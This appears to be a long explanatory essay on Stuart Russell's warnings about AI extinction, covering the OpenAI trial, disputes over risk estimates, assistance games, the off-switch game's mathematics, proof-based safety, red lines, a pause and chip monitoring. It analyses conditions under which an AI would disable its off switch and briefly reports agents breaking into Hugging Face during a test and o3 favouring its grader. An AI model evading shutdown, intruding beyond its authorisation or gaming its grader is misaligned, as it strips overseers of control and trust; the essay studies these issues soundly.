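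Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want the jury to hear about extinction. Musk repeated his fear that AI could kill everyone during two days on the witness stand, and on the third day she cut him off, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). Before the session on 30 April, she told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe either. "He can testify to the risks I've found credible," she said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). When Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, protested that "we all could die because of AI", she replied that plenty of people would not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands.

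Russell testified on 4 May, at a rate of $5,000 an hour. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he told the jury about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, and said that the first company to develop AGI would gain a very big and growing advantage. He also described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that this explained why a company might cut corners but did not show whether OpenAI had broken a specific promise. Russell had not been asked to review OpenAI's documents in detail.

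The ruling is weak evidence against Russell's warning. The judge's remark about credible risks suggests that she had doubts, but she mainly held that a case about a charity's promises was the wrong place to argue about extinction, and said that a federal court might one day try that question. The fee is a reason to read Russell's testimony carefully, but it is also weak evidence against his warning, because he was making the same argument in public in 2014, before OpenAI existed.

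### Are the numbers worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. With AI they have neither, so they rely on intuition, and expressing it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

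The surveys largely bear them out. Two groups of well-informed people differ by a factor of 170, and a change in wording doubles one median. People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities, so someone who writes "5 per cent" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". When the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public, the answers depended heavily on whether the question asked for a probability or for odds. In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one organiser wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

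Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable, but she argues that nobody can avoid guessing, because a government acts on a guess about the risk whether it lets companies build AGI or stops them. She thinks the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The survey also disproves the old assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried.

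Russell replies that the argument doesn't need a precise estimate. If the limit is 1 in 100 million, an estimate of 2.2 per cent can be a million times too high and the risk will still be over the limit. This is a strong answer to anyone who accepts that the risk is real but thinks the numbers are rough, and a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that the numbers measure anything. If a vivid story about extinction is enough to require a proof of safety, almost any new technology fails such a strict test.

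The reply therefore needs more than intuition to show that AI deserves this treatment and, say, a new battery doesn't. Russell argues that AI is dangerous because developers don't know what their systems are aiming at, agents have broken into real companies, and developers intend to make such agents more capable than people. These reasons don't give a probability of extinction, but they are a better basis for demanding proof than any survey.

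Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new technology. That would give society time to notice and correct failures. They also think people can keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access, even if nobody ever solves alignment.

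Hugging Face's experience in July supports the argument about ordinary means, since its monitoring caught the intruders, but gives less support to the argument about time. Slow adoption protects people from products they haven't bought yet, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. AI companies are also adopting AI far faster than other organisations, and Russell expects humans to lose control first in those companies' research.

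More specific objections, such as LeCun's view that designers will build in safeguards and the RAND researchers' doubts that anything could kill everyone, would lower a sensible estimate of the risk. But someone would have to be almost certain that these objections were right to put the risk within Russell's limit. Even 99.99 per cent confidence that safeguards would hold for the next century would leave room for a yearly risk about 100 times his limit.

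### Who gains from the warning

In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball objected in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has framed the debate and imposed a story of doom on everyone else. He says journalists assumed that Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they built the technology, and hardly asked where their claims came from. In his view, Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are dangerous and beyond ordinary understanding.

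Ball is right about expertise. Training a language model teaches someone very little about epidemics, wars or how governments behave in a crisis, and any forecast of extinction depends on all of these. But people outside the industry are worried too. Russell has been a university professor for four decades, and the 2022 superforecasters, who weren't selling AI, gave a figure thousands of times higher than his limit.

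Another objection is that warnings of extinction are marketing. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to do anything, which is attractive to investors. The Decoder accuses OpenAI of using such scenarios to build its brand. The company's record fits the charge, since its chief executive signed the 2023 warning and its lawyers later called the same warning alarmist when it threatened to hurt the company in court. This is a good reason to discount what companies say about extinction, whether they warn of it or dismiss it, though a claim that helps a company can still be true. Marketing also doesn't explain the positions of Coxon, who gave up his job, or Russell, who wants companies to prove their systems safe before selling them.

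In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Nicholas Grossman (2026) argues that existential risk deserves some attention, but that fixating on the apocalypse means ignoring harm that AI is already doing, often because people overrate the technology. His worst example is a strike in Iran, where he says the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He argues that governments have proven ways to deal with disruptive technology, and that "apocalyptic fantasies can be a useful distraction" for those who oppose using those methods.

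Legislators do have limited time, and a company would much rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than a lawsuit over a suicide. But Russell also addresses present harms. They made up most of his list for the jury, and in Munich he described transcripts in which a chatbot offered a suicidal child its company instead of suggesting a therapist. The Iranian case also matters to his argument about extinction, because he fears AI systems with access to weapons. If Grossman's account is right, AI got a part in choosing targets without breaking in or persuading anyone, because an army gave it that role before it could reliably tell a school from a military site.

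## Russell's alternative: machines unsure of what people want

Russell told Der Spiegel that AI must have a single objective, to promote human interests, according to osna.fm. He wants machines to serve people while remaining unsure what people want, because such a machine has a reason to ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off. He doesn't want anyone to write down what human interests are, and he has spent years attacking the approach in which people give a machine a fixed objective and hope they chose well.

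In October 2026, after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a job that developers finish before leaving a system to run on its own.

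### Three principles

*Human Compatible* gives developers three principles:

1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, however far in the future. A machine that followed his principles would have no aims of its own, so it would value staying switched on only as a way of helping people.

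The principles refer to preferences, while osna.fm's summary refers to interests, and the two can conflict. A machine that promoted a smoker's interests might hide the cigarettes, but one that served the smoker's preferences would have to work out whether the smoker would rather smoke or quit. It couldn't settle that just by seeing the smoker buy cigarettes every morning, because people's actions are often a poor guide to what they want. A chess player who makes a losing move, for example, usually still wants to win.

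### One reward, known only to the human

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague turned these ideas into mathematics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behavior. They point out that a robot using it might watch people in the morning and learn to want coffee for itself. In their version, now usually called an assistance game, the robot always aims at what is good for the human, so it learns to fetch the coffee.

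An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, *S*;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) that gives the probability of each next state *s*′ when the human does *a*ᴴ and the robot does *a*ᴿ in state *s*;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where θ stands for the human's preferences;
- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the starting state and θ;
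- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The human knows θ and the robot doesn't. At every step both players see the state, choose an action, and receive the same reward. Both therefore want to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ)].

The robot learns about θ by watching the human. After seeing an action *a*, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief to *P*(θ | *a*) = *P*(*a* | θ)*P*(θ)/*P*(*a*). The term *P*(*a* | θ) is an assumption about how a person with preferences θ would behave, so what the robot learns from an action depends on how it expects people to act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

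Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person first makes two items of stationery, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two paperclips would probably make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, and the robot takes that as a sign of near indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.04 at first but gains 3.2 from the robot's choice.

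### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the assistance game that bears most directly on Russell's warning. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it.

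Suppose the robot believes that *U* is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and +60. Acting at once is worth the average, 10. If the robot waits, there is a 40 per cent chance that the action is harmful and the human stops it, which gives 0, and a 60 per cent chance that the action is good and the human allows it, which gives an average of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than acting at once, so the robot does best to leave the switch alone.

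The result doesn't depend on these numbers. A human who decides correctly turns *U* into max(*U*, 0), because the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive. Whatever *U* is, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold on average, so

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the example, the extra 8 points come from the human preventing a 40 per cent chance of an average loss of 20.

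In Russell's coffee argument, a robot loses by being switched off because its objective stays the same whatever the human does. Here the human's decision is evidence about the objective. If the human reaches for the switch, the action is probably a bad idea, and the robot is better off not taking it. A lightning strike that cut the power would not be evidence about the objective, so the robot would have good reason to guard against it. Unlike an indifferent agent, the robot also has a reason to repair a broken switch, since a working one is worth 8 points.

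### When deferring stops paying

People make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability *p*, the robot gets the 18 points only when the human is right. When the human is wrong, good actions don't happen and bad ones do, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting is then worth

18(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 18 − 26*p*,

which falls below 10 once *p* exceeds 8/26, or about 31 per cent. Beyond that point, a robot trying to help the human does better by disabling the switch.

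That calculation assumes that people are as likely to get an important decision wrong as a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, a person would approve an action worth −1 almost half the time, but one worth −40 only about 2 per cent of the time. In the example, this person would be wrong in about 14 per cent of cases, and waiting would be worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if the same error rate applied to every decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the problem to other beliefs and other kinds of human error.

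A robot that is sure *U* is 10 gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 10, the same as acting, and if the human errs with probability *p*, waiting is worth only 10(1 − *p*). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch.

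This is awkward because a good assistant learns, and learning makes it more certain. Suppose that after a year with its owner the robot has narrowed its estimate to between −5 and +25. The average is still 10, but deferring to a human who never errs is now worth only about 10.4, so the robot will bypass the switch if the human errs more than 4 per cent of the time. This matters little if the robot has learned correctly, since it will rarely do anything its owner dislikes, but it is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong.

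A robot that has no idea what people want is useless to them, so developers can't solve this by making it permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified reduced the value of the robot's work, and that the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Asking also takes up people's time. If each request reduces the human's payoff by *c* points, waiting is worth 18 − *c* in the original example, so the robot should stop asking once *c* exceeds 8. For an agent that takes thousands of steps a day, even a small loss per question would add up.

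### Wrong models and missing facts

All of this assumes that the robot's beliefs are roughly right. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that an error in the machine's model of human preferences can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a programmer's mistake leaves the robot believing that *U* lies between 0 and 60, when the true range is −40 to +60. The robot then believes the action can't do harm, so if the human reaches for the switch, it concludes that the human has made a mistake. Waiting is worth 30(1 − *p*) and acting is worth 30, so the robot bypasses the switch even when the action would do harm, which is when people need the switch to work.

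Russell gives a partial answer in *Human Compatible*, where he proposes that the machine give some probability to every preference a person could have, so that none is set at exactly zero. This wouldn't help much. If the robot thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the action was worth −20 and otherwise expected it to be worth 30, it would bypass the switch whenever it thought the human was wrong more than about 0.07 per cent of the time. Carey preferred designs whose safety depends on one small, checked component instead of the machine's entire model of human preferences.

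A machine can also avoid the switch when its model is correct, simply because it and the human know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

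| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human has to decide without knowing which code it is. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees, and the average over both versions is 1. The assistant can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. Even though the assistant shares the human's goals exactly and the human is perfectly rational, the best plan for both of them still involves bypassing the off switch.

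The assistant could solve this by telling the human which code it has. The human could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them exchange only short messages, can each make the assistant defer less often. The messages never make the pair worse off on average, so a developer who looked only at results would see an improvement.

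This objection seems to me the most serious one for superintelligence, because such a machine would know many things it couldn't explain to people in time. It would often be right to go ahead, but someone who saw it avoid being switched off couldn't easily tell whether it was helping or had an objective of its own.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The inequality above holds for a machine that ranks its options by their average value. A machine that ranked them by their best possible result would score acting and waiting equally, at 60 points each, and would have no reason to ask. Nobody has shown that trained networks rank options by averages. A machine could also learn the wrong thing if a person approved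 an action because the machine had described it badly, since the approval would reflect the description more than the person's preferences.

### More than one person

The original assistance game has one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left people with competing objectives to future work, but any system that served humanity would face such conflicts immediately. It might then have a reason to prevent a particular person from switching it off. Suppose an action is worth 30 to Anna and −20 to Ben, and the robot aims to maximise the total. If Ben holds the off switch, he will press it, and the total will fall from 10 to 0. A robot that has both numbers therefore has a reason to disable Ben's switch, even though Ben is not mistaken about what he wants.

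The total also depends on the scale used for each person's numbers. Halving all of Anna's numbers wouldn't change her choices, because only their proportions affect what she does, but it would change the total from 10 to −5. A machine can't learn how to compare one person's gain with another's loss by watching people, so somebody has to decide, and the machine would then be carrying out that decision.

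*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common scale. If that is right, a person may have no complete set of preferences for the robot to discover. The machine in an assistance game is unsure which preferences the person has, but assumes that a consistent set exists. One response, taken in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), is to let the model leave some options unranked. Unranked options would make the machine's task harder, but I don't see that they defeat Russell's proposal, since a machine that couldn't rank two options would still have good reason to let a person choose.

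Preferences can also change, but the original definition keeps θ fixed. A machine that talks to people every day could change what they want, and making them like its plans might be easier than improving the plans. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game with many rounds in which the human's preference can differ between rounds and the assistant sees only the human's actions. This allows for changing preferences but doesn't settle which ones count when the machine caused the change.

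### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. A complete plan for the human must specify an action for every possible θ, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. With 10 actions and 20 possible preferences, there are 10²⁰ plans for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor and the need to assume that the human was rational, but they could still solve only small problems.

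Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in the video game Minecraft, again with Russell on the team. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can place or break blocks in the same space. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with ten block types, which gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for every correct block and lose a point for every wrong one.

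A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant, not knowing the goal, placed many wrong blocks at first, lost points for them, and learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one.

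Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained in ways resembling the early stages of a language model's training. One learned to predict a builder's actions, and the other also learned to copy an expert human assistant. In each case the builder was a computer model of a person.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
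| Trained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. The copying assistant got 1.7 and an expert human got 4.0. Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

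The experiment also tested different models of the human builder. Models that assumed near-perfect play were bad at predicting real players and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined planning with imitation of games recorded in 18 sessions with five people. These results matter for the off-switch game because its cleanest result assumes a rational human.

AssistanceZero shows that assistance games can work at a scale many researchers had thought out of reach. It provides little evidence about control, because the assistant had no off switch to protect and nothing to gain by deceiving anyone. The researchers could also train it on thousands of simulated houses because they had the blueprints, but nobody has an equivalent description of what humanity wants.

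### The stricter aim of proof

An assistance game gives a machine a reason to behave well if several assumptions hold. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Russell, Bengio and other researchers proposed a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A developer would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

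Russell told Handelsblatt that safety is simple to define for an aeroplane, because it should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. The world model would consist of the equations of flight, and the verifier would have to show that the autopilot keeps the plane up in any wind below a stated strength. Russell conceded that general-purpose AI is much harder. People can use it in countless ways, so nobody can list all the harm it might do.

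His two ideas are in some tension. Assistance games start from the view that people can't write down what they want, while a safety proof requires someone to write down what is unacceptable. Writing down what is unacceptable is easier, since a rule against a machine copying itself doesn't require a theory of how people should live. But a system could obey every such rule and still cause harm that nobody had thought to forbid.

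A proof also covers only the world described in the model. Let ε be the risk of harm that the proof allows, and δ the chance that the world model is seriously wrong. Then

*P*(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

Even if a developer proved that ε meets Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, a 1 per cent chance that the model had left out something important would mean the developer could not guarantee a risk below 1 per cent. For a chatbot, the model would have to predict how people respond to anything the chatbot might write, so δ would be large.

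Proving things about a network with billions of weights is also hard. A developer could avoid this by requiring the network to submit each plan with a proof, which a small separate program would check. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and people could examine the small program thoroughly. This is close to Carey's suggestion, and it looks more practical for a power grid or a laboratory robot than for a system that talks to the public.

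### How far language models are from this

In January Russell told Bomke that he and his colleagues had "initial answers" and a theoretical framework, which is a fair description. Today's language models don't follow his principles, because developers train them to earn high scores rather than to find out what the user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that scoring one reply at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. Language models also contain no explicit estimate of the user's goal that researchers could read, whereas researchers can read AssistanceZero's prediction for each block.

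The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates what is missing when an agent treats its goal as certain. In an assistance game, the agent would have been unsure of the goal itself, so doubt about whether it was authorised would have given it a reason to stop and ask.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers might train a language model in an assistance game. Another model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, the two would talk over many turns, and a judge given the task would score the result. Fooling the user wouldn't raise the assistant's score, because the judge would check whether the task was done. If hidden tests checked for bugs that the user would never notice, a programming assistant would have an incentive to look for them.

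This would probably produce better assistants, and it would remove one clear incentive to deceive. But the judge is itself a grader, so the model might learn to satisfy it instead of the user, much as OpenAI's o3 came to favour its grader. Russell's first principle describes the objective a safe machine should have, but developers don't yet know how to ensure that a neural network has it.

A proof of safety is even further off. Anthropic's August risk report offered judgements rather than proofs, and nobody has written a world model or safety specification that a verifier could use for a general-purpose language model. This makes Russell's estimate of up to ten years for the safeguards easier to understand. The estimate may well be optimistic, since at least some of the work has no agreed starting point.

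## A pause, red lines and licences

Russell expects the safeguards to take up to ten years and doesn't trust companies to wait for them, so he wants governments to require it. According to osna.fm's summary of the Der Spiegel interview, he called for immediate legislation and a moratorium on development but didn't specify the terms. He has given some of the terms elsewhere. In January, criticising Europe's AI law, he also said that any regulation is effective only if obeying it necessarily lowers the risk to an acceptable level.

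### A pause without an end date

In October 2025 Russell signed a statement against building superintelligence and commented, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Eight months later he wanted a moratorium. The two positions are compatible if the moratorium bars anyone from building AGI until researchers know how to make it safe, rather than until a fixed date. Ten years would then be Russell's guess at how long that will take. The pause would end early if the research went well, and could last for decades if it didn't.

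The further behind safety research is, the longer a pause has to be. In the earlier example with AI speeding up both kinds of research, loss of control was 3.9 years away and the safety work needed 5.5. A pause of 1.6 years would close that gap if safety research continued at the same speed. Running AI research at 71 per cent of its pace for the whole period (3.9/5.5 ≈ 0.71) would also close it, and is closer to the slowdown that Amodei wants. But if loss of control were one year away and the safety work needed ten, AI research would have to run at a tenth of its pace, which is almost a pause. Much of the disagreement between the two men is therefore about the size of the gap.

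Russell said in January that many of the promised benefits of AI don't require AGI, so a pause on his terms would still allow specialised programs such as those that predict how proteins fold.

### Acts that no system may perform

Since nobody can list all the harm that general-purpose AI might do, Russell proposes behavioural red lines, a short list of acts that AI systems must never perform. His examples in January were copying itself without human permission, posing as a human, and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. At the congressional hearing in July 2023, he had also proposed penalties that would require developers to switch off any system that copied itself or broke into other computers, and to recall from the market any system that violated the rules.

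The ban on self-copying is the easiest to enforce because a model's weights are either on another machine or not. Even so, an engineer who tells an agent to set up a backup server may unintentionally give it permission to copy itself. The ban on posing as a human, which resembles a rule in the EU's AI Act, is clear enough for a chatbot but less clear for an agent that writes emails in its owner's name. The ban on advising terrorists is the hardest to enforce because a model can seldom identify its user. Developers have to check users' identities or refuse everyone, including people with legitimate reasons to ask. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July break-in, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests.

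The agents in that break-in got into other computers, but as far as the published accounts show, they crossed none of the three lines Russell named in January. Any short list will have gaps like this. A system could cross none of the listed lines and still contribute to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Russell's better argument for red lines is that a developer would have to show in advance that its system won't cross them. Testing alone can't show this. If a system crosses a line in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of seeing no crossing in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes about 3/*p* tests. Three million tests without a crossing would therefore support a rate below one in a million, but a system used a billion times a day could still cross the line up to 1,000 times a day. The tests are also weaker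 evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. A developer would need to understand why its system behaves as it does, and red lines would give developers a commercial reason to work on that.

### Who has to prove it

Aviation regulators already require a level of safety that nobody could establish by testing. On large passenger aircraft, any failure that would destroy the plane must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Flying one plane for a billion hours would take 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate how often dangerous failures would coincide, which is possible because they designed the parts. Reactor builders make similar calculations. Russell wants AI developers to meet the same kind of standard before they build a system more capable than people, and also to show that the system benefits people.

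In most countries a developer may release a model unless somebody else can show that it breaks a law. For an ordinary product it matters little who has the burden of proof, because either side can do the tests. But neither side can prove that a frontier model is safe or that it is dangerous, so the model goes on sale if regulators have to show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe.

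Requiring a licence on Russell's terms would therefore work as a pause, because no developer could earn one today, so a government can't adopt his licensing scheme as a moderate alternative to his moratorium.

Drug approval is a less demanding model, since regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands if trials on enough patients go well. Similar trials would work for many of the harms AI does, such as bad medical advice, which affect people one at a time and leave a record. They would be poorly suited to loss of control, because a trial works only if people can stop it after the first serious failure.

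A licence would also have to cover more than sales. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so a licence to sell wouldn't have applied to them. Regulators license a reactor before anyone loads the fuel, and the equivalent for AI would be a licence to train a model and test it internally.

In September the Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comment for journalists, published nine researchers' responses to Amodei's call for a slowdown in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). They broadly found his proposals sensible but wanted them worked out, checked and tied to existing regulators. Licensing would require people to examine the applications, but Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety group at the University of Stuttgart, said that Germany has no professorship devoted to AI safety in the narrow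 sense and trains almost nobody to examine models independently. He also thinks the technology is now outpacing safety checks. heise online's *Debatte über KI-Pause* (2026) took its headline from a remark that every large kitchen in Germany has stricter controls, and described reactions among German-speaking researchers as mixed.

### A prohibition and a request for brakes

In October 2025, Russell and the other signatories of a Future of Life Institute statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would therefore apply even to a safe superintelligence if the public didn't want it.

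The signatories had little else in common. Fortune (2025) named Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking US military officer. The Decoder counted more than 1,000 signatures at the start, and the Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. The list is good evidence that the worry crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that it is correct, since most of the signatories have no special knowledge of AI.

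The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people who reject a lack of regulation may still want their country to develop it first. The relevant figure is the 64 per cent, a clear majority, though it comes from a poll by the organisation that wrote the statement.

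The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A law based on this definition would be hard to enforce, because a company learns what a model can do only after training it and can always say that it was aiming for something slightly less capable. The law would need a limit that an inspector could check before training began.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, makes a much smaller demand. Its signatories want the American government to help countries work out the technical methods and rules they would need to control the speed of automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

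The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. All of them work for companies that build frontier models. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan of Google, who worked with Russell on the off-switch game. Dawn Song of Meta also signed, and mentioned her evaluation work on ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face.

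These people know better than most outsiders how fast the research is moving, and they are asking for a way to restrain their own employers. But signing was a small sacrifice, since the letter would not delay any model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging agreement that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no company can risk beginning one alone.

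Someone also has to decide when to use the brake. Hagendorff thinks a sudden takeover by AI is unlikely and expects a chain of small incidents in which people give up a little more control each time. If he is right, the need to brake may never be obvious. The October statement avoids this problem because development stays stopped until someone makes the case for starting it. But its signatories have to persuade governments to act before the danger is obvious to everyone.

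### Counting chips

A pause would achieve little if countries could break it without anyone noticing. The most promising way to check compliance is to track the specialised chips needed to train frontier models. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, which rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and then check where they went.

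Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. The number of chips needed to finish a run of *C* calculations in *t* seconds is

*N* = *C*/(*rt*),

where *r* is the practical speed of one chip. For a run of 100 days, *N* is about 29,000. With their cooling, these chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes, and a building of that kind is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years for the same run.

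Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. The same chips train models and answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the difference harder to see from outside, because a model under training spends much of its time writing answers, as it does in ordinary use. Inspectors would have to work inside the data centres or rely on tamper-proof records of what each chip has computed, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets. (Russell once worked on the seismic network that listens for secret nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes instruments on other continents, but a training run produces only heat and an electricity bill.)

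Better training methods would be a bigger problem over ten years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that trend continued, it would halve 15 times during a ten-year pause, falling by a factor of about 33,000. A model that takes 29,000 chips 100 days to train at the start of the pause could then be matched at the end by a single chip running for about three months, and inspectors can't watch every chip in the world.

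The trend would probably slow during a pause, since companies find many of the improvements by running large experiments. But a limit on training runs could sustain a pause for a few years more reliably than for ten. To make it last ten years, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research into better methods, which would mean policing what scientists write and share.

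### China and models already released

Most objections to a pause concern competition with China. At the World Economic Forum in January, Amodei said that the race with China made slowing down very hard because the two sides could hardly reach an enforceable agreement, stol.it reported. Anthropic opposes a unilateral pause, arguing that it would only change who was ahead.

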